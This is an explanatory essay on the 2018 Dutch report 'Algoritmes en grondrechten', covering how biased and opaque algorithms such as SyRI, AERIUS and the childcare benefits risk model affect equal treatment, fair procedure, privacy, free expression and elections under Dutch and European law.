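# The 2018 Dutch report "Algoritmes en grondrechten" (Algorithms and Fundamental Rights)

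## What the ministry asked and how the researchers worked

*Algoritmes en grondrechten* (Algorithms and Fundamental Rights) is a 2018 legal study of how Big Data, the Internet of Things and artificial intelligence can harm fundamental rights in the Netherlands. Janneke Gerards, Remco Nehmelman and Max Vetzo of Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. They concluded that the three technologies can cause problems for every group of rights they examined, from privacy to the right to a fair trial. They attributed much of the trouble to the algorithms that all three technologies use, because their workings are hard to see and their results are less neutral than people assume.

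The ministry's brief led to one research question: how does the use of these technologies harm, or possibly harm, fundamental rights in the Netherlands? Gerards and colleagues interpreted "harm" broadly and looked for rights problems (in Dutch, *knelpunten*), meaning points where a technology may limit a right or people's effective enjoyment of it. They did not try to settle whether anyone had broken the law. They only occasionally and briefly mention ways the same technologies might help people exercise their rights.

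Dutch bodies had already raised concerns about digitalisation. A government commission studied fundamental rights in the digital age around 2000, a state commission on the Constitution returned to the subject in 2010, and two advisory bodies, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy and the Rathenau Institute, published on digitalisation in 2016 and 2017. The Utrecht researchers found that this work lacked a systematic legal study of the Dutch situation that went beyond data protection and informational privacy (control over information about oneself) to other fundamental rights.

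### Authors and versions

Gerards was professor of fundamental rights law and Nehmelman professor of public institutional law. Vetzo was a student in Utrecht's Legal Research master's programme, and the research doubled as his master's thesis. In the Utrecht University interview *Discriminated by an algorithm*, Gerards credits him with an important part of the research. According to *Book and Article*, the university's description of the thesis project, the writing took three months, with six or seven progress meetings. The professors guided and reviewed the work, then handled publication. Three months was quick for a report with 129 pages of text and almost forty pages of references.

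The report is dated March 2018 and reached the House of Representatives on 23 August, with a covering letter from the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren. In the letter, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Ollongren (2018) called the work important and solid and promised a substantive response after the summer. The publisher Boom also published the study as a book in the series of Utrecht's Montaigne Centre, which researches the rule of law and the administration of justice. Page numbers may differ between the two editions, so it helps to check which one a page reference belongs to.

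### A quick scan from the desk

The report is based on desk research, without fieldwork or system audits. The researchers read Dutch and English legal scholarship, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice, Dutch case law, and occasionally decisions of the UN Human Rights Committee. They relied on information-technology articles and government reports for the technology.

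Gerards and colleagues call the result a "quick scan", an inventory that does not claim to be complete. They acknowledge that parts of it rest on expectations and assumptions, because the effects of the technologies were still hard to predict. Organisations also kept some Big Data applications confidential and were still experimenting with others, so outsiders could not easily form a full picture.

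This limits what the study can prove. Its explanations of court decisions are well supported. But when the researchers write that a system could put some group at a disadvantage, they are reasoning from general properties of algorithms and other people's research, and have no measurements of their own.

The researchers also left out two bodies of law, data protection and social rights such as the right to social security. They excluded data protection on the ground that others had already studied it extensively. The study therefore doesn't cover the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which began to apply two months after the report was published. The privacy chapter also relies mainly on rulings from the Strasbourg court, because most of the Luxembourg court's privacy rulings concern personal data. The researchers give no reason for excluding social rights, which is the odder choice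 because one of their main Dutch examples is a system for detecting welfare fraud.

### Three technologies and what they share

The Internet of Things is the network of everyday objects that contain sensors and connect to the internet, such as thermostats, cars and wristbands that measure a pulse. Ordinary internet use produces data when someone does something, such as typing a search query, but a connected thermostat collects and sends data about a household without anyone having to act.

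Big Data has no agreed definition, but most authors describe it by the volume of the data, the variety of the sources and the velocity with which organisations collect and analyse them. For people's rights, the method of analysis matters more than the amount of data. Traditional analysts start with a hypothesis and test it, whereas Big Data software searches for any patterns in the data. These patterns are correlations, which may or may not reflect a cause. Gerards and colleagues give an example from Illinois, where officials found that children with books at home did better in exams. The governor considered sending every child a book each month. It later turned out that these children did better even if they never read the books, because having books at home was a sign of parents who had created a good place to study.

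The same analysis can produce profiles of groups. A second weakness is that these profiles can be wrong about individuals even when they are accurate on average. Residents of a postcode area may earn €60,000 on average while many of them earn far less, and an organisation that assumes each resident earns €60,000 will be wrong about those people.

The researchers use "artificial intelligence" to mean machines that decide, solve problems and learn, or that do things that would require intelligence if a person did them. The most important branch for the study is machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Deep learning, the most advanced form they discuss, works in layers. A face-recognition system, for example, might first pick out the contours of a face, then the eyes and nose, then the proportions between them, and finally compare the result with faces it has processed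 before. The report's examples are typical of early 2018 and include IBM's quiz-winning computer Watson, care robots, and software that reads emotions from faces.

Connected objects supply data, Big Data analysis extracts patterns from the data, and machine learning provides many of the techniques for this analysis. The study concentrates on algorithms because all three use them.

### Smart algorithms

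An algorithm is a set of instructions that turns input into output to solve a problem. An algorithm for finding the highest number in a list, for example, takes the first number as the maximum, compares every other number with it, and replaces the maximum whenever it finds a higher one. A simple thermostat also follows a fixed rule, switching on the heating when the temperature drops below a set point. Gerards and colleagues call algorithms like these "dumb". They call an algorithm smart if it learns by feeding earlier results back into its training data and adjusting its own rules accordingly.

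SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for detecting social security fraud. Municipalities, the benefits agencies, the labour inspectorate and the Tax Administration used it together. It could combine many kinds of records, including employment, health insurance and tax data. First, a body called the Inlichtingenbureau linked the files and matched them against a risk model. The minister was responsible for this model, but in practice the inspectorate designed it. Inspectorate staff then analysed the potential hits again and decided which people merited a risk report. The agencies that received a report had to investigate whether there was really fraud before anyone could impose a sanction.

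The researchers describe algorithms as opaque, non-neutral human constructs. People design them, and their choices affect the outcome. In SyRI's case, somebody had to decide which files to link and which combinations of facts counted as a sign of risk. Such choices can reflect the values or prejudices of the people who make them. The data from which an algorithm learns can also be biased in ways that put some people or groups at a disadvantage.

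*Algoritmes en grondrechten* attributes the opacity of algorithms to complexity and secrecy. To understand a result, one has to understand the program, the particular dataset and the task for which they were combined, and sometimes also a second algorithm that supplied part of the input. Even computer experts do not always manage this. In 1991, the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau was trying to build a self-driving car. It swerved towards the side of the road at a bridge, and back in the laboratory he found it almost impossible to work out why. Organisations can also have commercial or security reasons for keeping an algorithm secret. If the Tax Administration published its fraud-detection algorithm, for example, taxpayers could tailor their returns to it. An agency can decide to end secrecy, but citizens may still not understand a very complex model after it is published.

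By 2018, smart algorithms were widely used in lending, policing, news feeds and health care. "Algoritmes en grondrechten" also covers decisions that formally remain with a person. It argues that a bank employee will not easily depart from an automated credit check, because people mostly lack the time, skills and insight into the algorithm to form their own judgement. If that is right, the human review in SyRI's second stage offered less protection than it seems to on paper. But the argument comes from the literature, and the researchers did not observe inspectorate staff at work, so how far it held for them is an open question.

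The term "smart" is also somewhat loose, as the case of SyRI shows. The researchers' description of the system does not make clear whether its risk model learned from data or applied rules written by officials. The difference may matter little to the people affected, since an undisclosed fixed rule is just as hard to contest.

### The rights and where they come from

Gerards and colleagues sort the rights into four groups:

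- Privacy rights cover private life, personal autonomy and human dignity, together with the freedom to hold a belief or opinion without expressing it.
- Equality rights cover equal treatment and the ban on discrimination.
- Freedoms include expression, access to information, religious expression, demonstration, association and the vote.
- Procedural rights are the right to a fair trial and the right to an effective remedy.

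Lawyers often count privacy among the freedoms, but the researchers gave it its own group because it is so complex and so relevant to their subject.

Most of the law comes from three documents: the Dutch Constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. They overlap a good deal. The Charter's article on private life, for example, has the same content and scope as Article 8 of the ECHR. But the documents set different tests for restricting a right. Under Article 10 of the Constitution, a restriction on private life must rest on an act of parliament that is specific enough for the situation. A municipal bylaw alone is not enough, even to close a house from which people deal drugs. Article 10 does not require the restriction to be necessary, whereas Article 8 of the ECHR requires a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.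 Under Article 8, the rules must also be accessible and foreseeable and protect people against arbitrary use. A government data system based on a sufficiently specific act of parliament could therefore satisfy the Constitution and still violate the ECHR. The ECHR allows no restriction at all on a few freedoms, such as holding a belief.

In the classic view, fundamental rights require the state not to interfere. Two other doctrines extend the reach of these rights, and both are important here because private companies run many of the algorithms in question.

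A positive obligation is a duty of the state to act to protect a right. Some of these duties are procedural, such as providing a remedy to people who believe the state has violated their rights. Others require practical measures. The Strasbourg court weighs the interests on both sides to decide what it can reasonably expect of a state, and it has reached different results in two cases about noise. In *Moreno Gómez v. Spain* (2004), it held that the authorities should have acted against the noise of bars in a residential area, mainly because they had failed to apply their own policy. In *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), it did not require the government to reduce night flights at Heathrow, partly because of the economic interests involved. The court would have to weigh interests in the same way to decide whether a state had a duty to protect people from algorithms, so the answer would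 depend on the case.

Horizontal effect is the influence of fundamental rights on relations between private parties. In the Netherlands it is usually indirect. One citizen cannot simply invoke the Constitution's privacy article against another, but a court can take privacy into account when it applies ordinary civil law. In the classic Dutch case, from 1987, a mother on welfare in Edam lost part of her benefit because her neighbour, who happened to work for the agency that paid it, spied on her. The Supreme Court held that he had intruded on her private life and thereby committed an unlawful act against her.

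The two doctrines overlap where the state has to regulate how private parties treat each other. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer who monitored an employee's communications, the Strasbourg court required states to have rules for such monitoring, including advance notice to employees and access to a court. An employee who objects to a workplace full of sensors would rely on such rules, or on a civil judge's duty to follow the Strasbourg case law in disputes between private parties.

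## How biased and opaque algorithms affect equal treatment and fair procedure

Gerards and colleagues accept that handing decisions to a computer can improve equal treatment, because human prejudice causes a lot of discrimination. But they point out that data mining is designed to distinguish between people. It sorts them into groups or predicts a number for each of them, such as life expectancy, and an organisation then treats them accordingly. Such differences in treatment are lawful if the organisation can justify them by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are suitable, necessary and proportionate. Courts require a much stronger justification when the difference disadvantages people on a protected ground such as ethnicity or sex.

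### How bias gets in

"Algoritmes en grondrechten" describes a possible feedback loop in predictive policing. If the police patrol certain neighbourhoods heavily because many residents belong to ethnic minorities, police databases will fill up with records about these residents, even if burglary and robbery are no more common there than elsewhere. A model trained on the records will treat belonging to a minority as a sign of risk. Dutch police already had a program, the Criminaliteits Anticipatie Systeem (Crime Anticipation System), that produced heat maps for planning patrols. If risk profiles like this feed into the maps, more officers will go to the same streets and come back with more records.

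The labels in the data can also carry bias. In another of the report's examples, a company trains a recruitment algorithm on earlier applicants whom it has labelled "successful" because they quickly rose to higher posts. If a glass ceiling has kept women at the company out of those posts for years, few of them will have that label. The algorithm then treats the absence of women in senior posts as a sign of failure and ranks new female applicants lower, so a personnel manager who invites only the high scorers will see few women.

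An algorithm's design can put a group at a disadvantage even when the data are accurate. The programmer has to choose what the algorithm should predict, called the target. An employer who wants people to stay might choose staff turnover. If people with a chronic illness leave earlier on average, the algorithm will then recommend against hiring them.

These recruitment examples are hypothetical, but researchers have measured bias in an American health care algorithm. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes this widely used commercial algorithm for allocating extra care. Its designers used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their needs. Americans of colour are less well insured on average, so less money goes to their care, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than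 equally ill white patients. The scores were less skewed when researchers chose a more relevant target, such as the presence of chronic conditions.

Deleting a protected ground, such as ethnicity, from the data often fails to prevent discrimination. Postcodes are closely tied to ethnicity, so a lender that gives everyone in a poor district a lower credit score will exclude many people from ethnic minorities without recording anyone's ethnicity. Removing postcodes as well may not be enough because, as Weerts explains, a self-learning model looks for complex relations between variables. If the target is correlated with a protected ground, an accurate model will reproduce the correlation even without the obvious stand-ins. Gerards and colleagues mention research suggesting that developers may even need to keep the protected data to prevent discrimination.

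Someone can also use an algorithm to discriminate on purpose. Employers could always keep out foreigners by asking for native speakers. With data mining, they can search for remote, seemingly trivial indicators that reveal race, sex or political preference and select on those, which is called masking. To an outsider, the result looks the same as accidental discrimination, although Dutch criminal law punishes intentional discrimination more heavily than discrimination without proven intent.

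### What one person can prove

Equal treatment law applies only once there is a concrete disadvantage. An insurer may use data on ethnicity to estimate the risk it runs as a company. It risks breaking the law when some customers have to pay more as a result, but those customers have to find out about this before they can challenge it.

An invented example shows how hard that is. A municipality runs a risk model on 1,000 people who receive benefits. It flags 60 of the 200 people in one ethnic group (30%) and 80 of the 800 others (10%). Anyone with the full list could calculate these rates, but each person sees at most their own flag, which looks the same whether or not the model is fair. A woman who finds five friends who were also flagged learns little more, because she doesn't know how many people in either group were not flagged.

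She could try to prove direct discrimination, which is worse treatment based on the protected ground itself. This would be worthwhile because specific equal treatment laws usually protect people better against direct discrimination than the general rules do. But if the municipality discloses nothing, she has to show that someone in exactly the same position, apart from the protected ground, would have been treated differently. The model may have used only neutral-looking facts that correlate with ethnicity. If ethnicity was an input, it was probably one of dozens, which makes it difficult to say that the decision was based on it.

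Several laws prohibit discrimination, but they differ in scope. EU rules against sex discrimination cover insurance and loans, but the EU directive that covers religion and sexual orientation applies only to work. The Dutch Algemene wet gelijke behandeling (General Equal Treatment Act) also covers goods and services. Gerards and colleagues see Article 1 of the Constitution and Article 14 of the ECHR as a safety net with less concrete standards. A claimant whom an algorithm flagged because of a mix of factors may not know which of these laws to invoke.

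Under the case law, a victim of discrimination need not have the characteristic in question, so in this respect the law suits algorithms rather well. If Facebook selects job advertisements for a user because its software classifies him as gay, that can be discrimination even if he is straight. An applicant can also complain if an algorithm gives her a lower score because she looks after someone with a chronic illness.

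A claim of indirect discrimination is more promising. Indirect discrimination means using a seemingly neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The claimant has to show that the results are disproportionately bad for her group, but not whether the fault lies in the data or the design. The organisation then has to justify the results. In the invented example, the difference between 30% and 10% would be strong initial evidence. But to show such a pattern, she needs data on a large number of cases, which the municipality holds.

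A claimant without her own figures can sometimes rely on existing research into the technology, although outsiders are unlikely to have studied a municipality's risk model. A Dutch student complained about exam-surveillance software that had trouble detecting her face. She had no figures for her university, but she cited general research showing that face detection often works less well on dark skin. In an interim ruling in 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted this as grounds for suspecting indirect discrimination by race. The university then had to rebut the suspicion, which it did in 2023 with data about the exams.

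### What the group figures add

Weerts examined how far statistical measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination, using the scientific literature and interviews with 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. The selection rate (30% and 10% in the example) comes closest to the first legal question, whether one group fares worse. Selection for a fraud check already counts as a disadvantage, even if no penalty follows. A higher risk score can also count, even if it stays below the threshold for a check.

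The municipality would probably reply that people in the first group break the rules more often. An analyst can test this with the false positive rate, the share of people who did nothing wrong but whom the model flagged anyway. Suppose the invented municipality checks all 1,000 people and finds irregularities in a tenth of each group, 20 people in the first and 80 in the second, and the model had flagged half of them in each group. Among people who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged 50 out of 180 in the first group, or 28%, and 40 out of 720 in the second, or less than 6%, so the municipality's explanation would be false.

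Municipalities don't check everyone, so they know the truth only about the people they have investigated. The model or an official picked most of these people, so nobody can reliably calculate the false positive rate without further assumptions. Random checks would help, but some of the people Weerts interviewed said these were hard to defend inside their organisation because inspectors dislike spending time on cases where they expect to find nothing. Small groups are also a problem, because in a group of ten, one flag more or less changes the selection rate by ten percentage points.

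Many organisations can't split their figures by group, which makes it harder to find out whether an algorithm harms minorities. To protect minorities, the GDPR in principle forbids organisations to process data on matters such as ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and the Netherlands has no general legal exception for testing algorithms. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, can help with migration background but has no data on religion or sexual orientation.

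Even with perfect data, someone would have to make a legal judgement about which people are in a comparable situation. For fraud checks in one branch of small business, the relevant comparison is with the ethnic make-up of that branch rather than of the Dutch population. There is also no set percentage at which a difference becomes discrimination. Computer scientists often cite an American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's, but it has no standing in Dutch law. Several interviewees said that developers should not have to make these judgements themselves.

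In 2018, Gerards and colleagues treated opacity mainly as an obstacle for the victim. In the later Eindhoven study, Weerts points out that an organisation has to show that its criteria are relevant and necessary, which is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, if a complex self-learning model produced the difference between groups. Opacity therefore becomes a problem for the organisation once group figures are available, but those figures are hard to obtain.

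For example, DUO, the Dutch agency for student grants, checks whether students who receive the higher grant for living away from home really do so. Outside auditors linked its selections to data from Statistics Netherlands. According to Weerts, they found that staff had manually selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. No individual student could have calculated this difference. Because staff made these selections, the difference can't be attributed entirely to DUO's algorithm.

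### From an unexplained decision to an unequal trial

Gerards and colleagues find a second set of problems, which concern procedural rights. To contest a decision, people need to know about it. If an algorithm rules out a job seeker for a vacancy, that person may never see the advertisement. People also need to know the reasons for a decision. The Strasbourg court has accepted that someone cannot effectively challenge an administrative decision in court if the authority has not explained it properly. In one of the report's examples, a popular teacher lost her job because a model gave her too low a score based on pupils' test results. The school could not show her how the model worked because of a licence agreement with the model's programmer, so she could not contest the score.

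Getting to court does not solve this. Equality of arms requires that neither party be at a substantial disadvantage, for example by lacking information that the other has. A suspect on legal aid whose prosecution rests on a Big Data analysis will rarely be able to examine the analysis in detail. Computer experts cost money, which favours the state and large companies. If even the experts can't work out what happened, the party with the burden of proof loses. In a Dutch criminal case, the defence bears this burden when it argues that the police obtained evidence unlawfully.

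Administrative judges may also have to assess a decision by the facts at the time the authority made it. If the dataset changes constantly, they can do this only if someone has kept the old version. If the algorithm has also been rewriting its own rules, Gerards and colleagues consider the check almost impossible.

Judges can also become dependent on such systems. In Wisconsin, a judge took a high risk score from the commercial program COMPAS into account when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Neither the judge nor Loomis could examine how the program calculated the score, because the program belonged to a private company. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. Gerards and colleagues worry that a judge who blindly follows a program from another government body is no longer fully independent. They also think that software that compares judgments could help judges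 treat similar cases alike.

### Two rulings from May 2017

Dutch courts had already faced this problem. AERIUS is government software that calculates how much nitrogen an activity, such as enlarging a livestock farm, will deposit on protected nature areas. At the time, activities with very low deposits needed no permission, those with somewhat higher deposits required a notification, and those depositing more than one mole of nitrogen per hectare per year needed a permit. Applicants attached an AERIUS calculation, and the authority could use it to grant the permit if the deposit fitted within the amount set aside by the national nitrogen programme. An environmental group challenged a series of permits.

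The case reached the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), its ruling of 17 May, describes the program as a tool for partly automated decisions. The court reasoned that such a program can be a black box to the people affected, because they cannot check how the authority reached its decision, and that this can leave them in an unequal position in court. It therefore ordered the responsible ministers and state secretary to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on their own initiative. Outsiders had to be able to assess these or have an expert do so, and the courts had to be able to review the decisions.

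Anyone could enter a farm into AERIUS on a public website and get a number, but outsiders could not see why the number came out as it did. RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, later examined AERIUS and found that the program worked correctly. It also found that the government had given no reasons for some policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than elsewhere. An audit of the calculations alone would have missed these unexplained decisions.

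Two weeks after the AERIUS ruling, on 31 May 2017, the District Court of Amsterdam decided a case about the algorithm that allocates children to secondary schools. A letter of 8 May, *Informatiebrief Matching Amsterdam* (2017), had explained that the algorithm aimed to place as many children as possible at their first choice, and that any procedure would leave a small number without a place at a school on their list. Parents of some children who had lost out also wanted an analysis of how the match had come about. The court refused their request, holding that the article of civil procedure they relied on gives access to particular documents, while they were asking for answers to a series of questions.

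Gerards and colleagues call this reasoning formalistic and conclude that the civil court gave less weight to equality of arms than the Council of State. The contrast is probably less sharp, because the Amsterdam court ruled only that this article could not give the parents what they asked for, not that parents have no right to understand the algorithm. A request for the technical documentation might have gone differently. In August 2018, the Supreme Court took much the same broader approach as the Council of State in a ruling on automated valuations of homes for tax purposes.

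### The childcare benefits scandal

In the following years it emerged that the benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. A self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Weerts, citing that investigation and a 2022 inquiry by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, writes that the office's approach to fraud hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder than others.

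This discrimination was cruder than most of what Gerards and colleagues had warned about, because the model used nationality directly as an input rather than a stand-in such as postcode. In theory, that is the easiest kind of discrimination to prove. But a parent with a letter from the benefits office could not see it, and a regulator had to use its power to demand files to establish it. The scandal supports the report's argument about invisibility more than its argument about hidden correlations.

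The childcare benefits scandal fits the procedural argument less well. Parents struggled to find out what they had done wrong, and Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications were not told why the score was high. This supports the 2018 report's doubts about human review. But many parents went to court and lost for a reason unrelated to algorithms. Until October 2019, the Council of State read the law to mean that parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance. That case law would have been an obstacle even if judges had fully understood the risk model.

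### A right to an explanation

The GDPR, which the 2018 study left out, offers a newer way to get reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of ten euros a month after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her. The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency invoked trade secrets, it had to show the information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

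The teacher with the secret score would have had a much better case under this ruling if the decision counted as automated. The same court had already interpreted that term broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), where it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score, even though that company formally decides.

The new right is less useful for proving discrimination, because it only gives people an explanation of their own result. A woman flagged by the hypothetical municipality could learn which facts about her had affected her result, and perhaps recognise one as a proxy for ethnicity. She would not learn that the model had flagged 30% of her group and 10% of everyone else.

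## Privacy, free expression and voting, and the report's ranking of urgency

Discrimination and unfair procedure usually arise when an organisation makes a decision about someone, but privacy can suffer earlier, while the organisation is only collecting data. Gerards and colleagues list many privacy problems. In *Algoritme-gedreven technologieën en grondrechten*, a 2019 summary of the study, Vetzo and Gerards write that there are so many because privacy rights are broad and the technologies can give a detailed picture of people's lives.

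### When records become surveillance

Much of the data about a person comes from others. The average Dutch person appears in hundreds of databases, which together can show what they buy, where they work and travel, and whom they talk to. Connected devices add data that nobody used to record, such as stress and sleep. Software can also infer facts that a person never disclosed. In a much-repeated story, a shop's algorithm estimated that a teenager was pregnant, and her father found out because the shop sent her coupons for baby products.

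The European Court of Human Rights held in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001) that the right to private life can cover what people do in public once someone makes a systematic or permanent record of it. A network of sensors that records every time a woman crosses a square may therefore interfere with her private life, even though a police officer seeing her cross would not. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the court added that governments' ability to build detailed profiles of citizens' intimate lives calls for very close scrutiny.

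Such surveillance can still be lawful if it is based on a precise law. People can't object to secret surveillance while it is happening, so the law has to limit officials in advance by stating what they may collect, how long they may keep it and who checks them. In *Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland* (2016), about an insurer that had a claimant secretly filmed, the court said precision matters more as technology becomes more sophisticated. Gerards and colleagues cite Dutch criticism that the general article on police duties is too vague a basis for data mining. The Strasbourg court had not yet decided how intrusive data mining is, so it was unclear how precise a law on it had to be.

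*Algoritmes en grondrechten* also uses the Swiss case to show that surveillance by a private party can violate privacy. The case is weak support because the insurer was carrying out a compulsory state scheme and the court treated it as a public authority. *Bărbulescu*, the case about an employee's communications, fits better because the employer was a private company.

Employers could encourage or require staff to wear wristbands that track their activity, and insurers could offer lower premiums in exchange for health data. Gerards and colleagues think this inevitably creates a rights problem, since a wristband gives a far more complete picture than a camera. A customer can refuse the offer, but will then pay more than those who accept. The state may have to regulate such schemes under its positive obligations.

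Other privacy problems in the study concern autonomy and dignity. An organisation that uses a group profile judges a person by incomplete data, and then by the group those data place them in. The researchers call this de-individualisation. They also worry that relatives will visit a grandmother less often if a care robot keeps her company, although a robot that helps her get about could equally increase her contact with people.

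Surveillance can also have a chilling effect, meaning that people change what they say or do because they think someone may be watching. The classic example is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a round prison. Prisoners can see the guard tower but not whether the guard is looking at them, so they behave as if he always is. Gerards and colleagues cite legal recognition of the effect but no measurements, though some evidence existed. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations about American surveillance in June 2013. The study measured behaviour rather than fears, but it was a before-and-after comparison, so it can't exclude other causes.

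### Ranking, removing and pressing others to remove

The researchers start their chapter on free expression by crediting the internet with giving people more sources and more ways to publish. But search engines and social media now decide much of what reaches an audience. They have to rank pages, because they can't make every page equally easy to find, and how they rank them matters for the right to receive information. Research cited in the study found that search engines favoured pages that were commercial, in English or already popular. A company can also push down a particular site, as the website Search King accused Google of doing.

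A platform that personalises content records what a user clicks on, predicts what will interest them and shows them more of it. Users don't see what the platform left out, so they may not notice that their view has narrowed. Eli Pariser called the result a filter bubble in a 2011 book. Gerards and colleagues are inconsistent about the evidence. They write that such personalisation increases polarisation, but shortly afterwards they write that it is unclear whether filter bubbles exist.

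Their caution has held up better. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources in thousands of American users' feeds by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. Users' political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment can't rule out effects that build up over years, but it counts against the idea that a more varied feed quickly makes people less polarised.

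Platforms also remove posts, and they do this in three ways:

- An algorithm checks a post between upload and publication, mostly without human involvement.
- The platform searches through published posts for unwanted material and deletes what it finds.
- Users report a post, and usually a human moderator then decides.

"Algoritmes en grondrechten" identifies checks before publication as the greatest concern, because a blocked post never reaches anyone. Algorithms make mistakes, and even people disagree about what counts as extremist or pornographic. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, removed it again when Norway's prime minister posted it, and later apologised. Users who expect their posts to be blocked or removed may post only what seems safe, which is another chilling effect.

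The Dutch Constitution forbids the state to require prior permission for what people publish. Gerards and colleagues point out that a government can have a similar effect by pressuring platforms, which they call indirect public censorship. Under a 2017 German law, social media companies risked fines of up to €50 million if they did not remove illegal content in time. A platform may be fined for leaving an illegal post online but not for deleting a lawful one, so it has reason to delete whenever it is in doubt. The user then sees only a company applying its own terms, which makes it hard to tell what legal basis the restriction has or whether the user could have foreseen it.

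Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms to tell users why their posts were removed. All but the smallest companies must also handle complaints. Users can therefore contest an excessive removal, but only after it has happened.

The study says less about demonstrations. A municipality could use a risk profile of the organisers and likely participants to ban a protest. It could also use better information to put security measures in place and allow a protest it would otherwise have banned. If the profile rated far-left groups as riskier than far-right ones without good reason, the problem would be discrimination. The researchers reach much the same conclusion about decisions to ban an association.

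### What the election experiments measured

Voters need varied information and the freedom to make up their own minds. Campaigns can use data to target them, automated accounts can flood a debate, and platforms can change what voters see. Gerards and colleagues support these concerns with American experiments that measured rather different things.

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed a reminder to vote to about 60 million users, most of whom also saw pictures of friends who had clicked "I Voted". In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) compared these users with a control group that saw no message, and checked a sample of users against public voting records. They estimated that the message led to 340,000 extra votes, about 0.14% of the voting-age population. About 60,000 of these votes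 came from people responding directly to the message, and 280,000 came from its indirect effect through friends.

The experiment measured turnout, not whom people voted for, but a reminder can still favour one side. At the time of the 2018 study, a Dutch advisory referendum was valid only if turnout reached 30%, so opponents of a proposal could do better by staying at home than by voting. Turnout in the 2016 referendum on the EU's agreement with Ukraine was 32%, so a slightly lower turnout might have made the result invalid.

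According to the study, search engines can change the voting behaviour of 20% of undecided voters. The figure comes from Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*. They had people look up candidates on a mock search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate higher, and asked them before and after whom they would vote for. The American participants chose between candidates they knew little about, from an Australian election. A later experiment used undecided voters during India's 2014 election.

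The 20% refers to growth in the favoured candidate's existing support. If 50 out of 100 participants supported that candidate beforehand, a 20% effect brings the number to 60, so ten people have switched. The researchers recorded stated preferences straight after the search, not ballots. Gerards and colleagues point out that voters can't see when results have been re-ranked, so they don't know that anyone is influencing them. Google denied ever having re-ranked results to manipulate users. The experiments show that rankings can influence people who have little other information, but not that a search engine has swung an election.

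### Why equality and procedure came first

Gerards and colleagues are reluctant to rank the problems. They write that the rights are closely connected and the technologies keep changing, which makes it hard to say which rights suffer most. At most, they think, some problems are less urgent than others.

The researchers put de-individualisation, chilling effects, filter bubbles and the loss of autonomy in this group because there was no hard empirical evidence of concrete harm. This is a reason to wait for better evidence, and they do say "for now". But they apply the standard unevenly. They had no measurements of discrimination by Dutch algorithms either, yet they treat the mere possibility of bias as a reason for urgency on equal treatment. There was better evidence of bias from abroad, which makes the difference easier to defend, though they don't make that argument.

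The researchers also consider surveillance less urgent, as a new variant of an old problem. In their view, the legal questions are not very different from those about tapping a phone or following someone in the street. This is the weakest premise, because following a person takes an officer's time and the police have to choose whom to follow, whereas a system that links files can cover an entire neighbourhood. The researchers' own remark about the wristband and the camera supports this objection.

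Equal treatment comes near the top because any algorithm may be biased and bias can affect every other right. A biased model can keep someone off a candidate list, delete their posts or influence a judge. These examples show how widely bias can spread, but not how serious it is in each case. Surveillance is also widespread, since an algorithm that assesses people needs data about them.

The argument for procedural rights is stronger. If people can't find out why an organisation made a decision, or can't contest it in a fair trial, they can't enforce their rights to privacy, equality or free speech either. This premise doesn't depend on how often algorithms go wrong. The researchers conclude that equal treatment and procedural rights need urgent attention, with both technical and legal solutions.

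### The SyRI judgment

On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court struck down SyRI on privacy grounds (*ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*). The 2018 study had used SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, as an example. Human rights lawyers, privacy groups, a national council of benefit recipients and two individuals had sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They challenged the legislation itself, so they didn't need to find someone the system had wrongly flagged.

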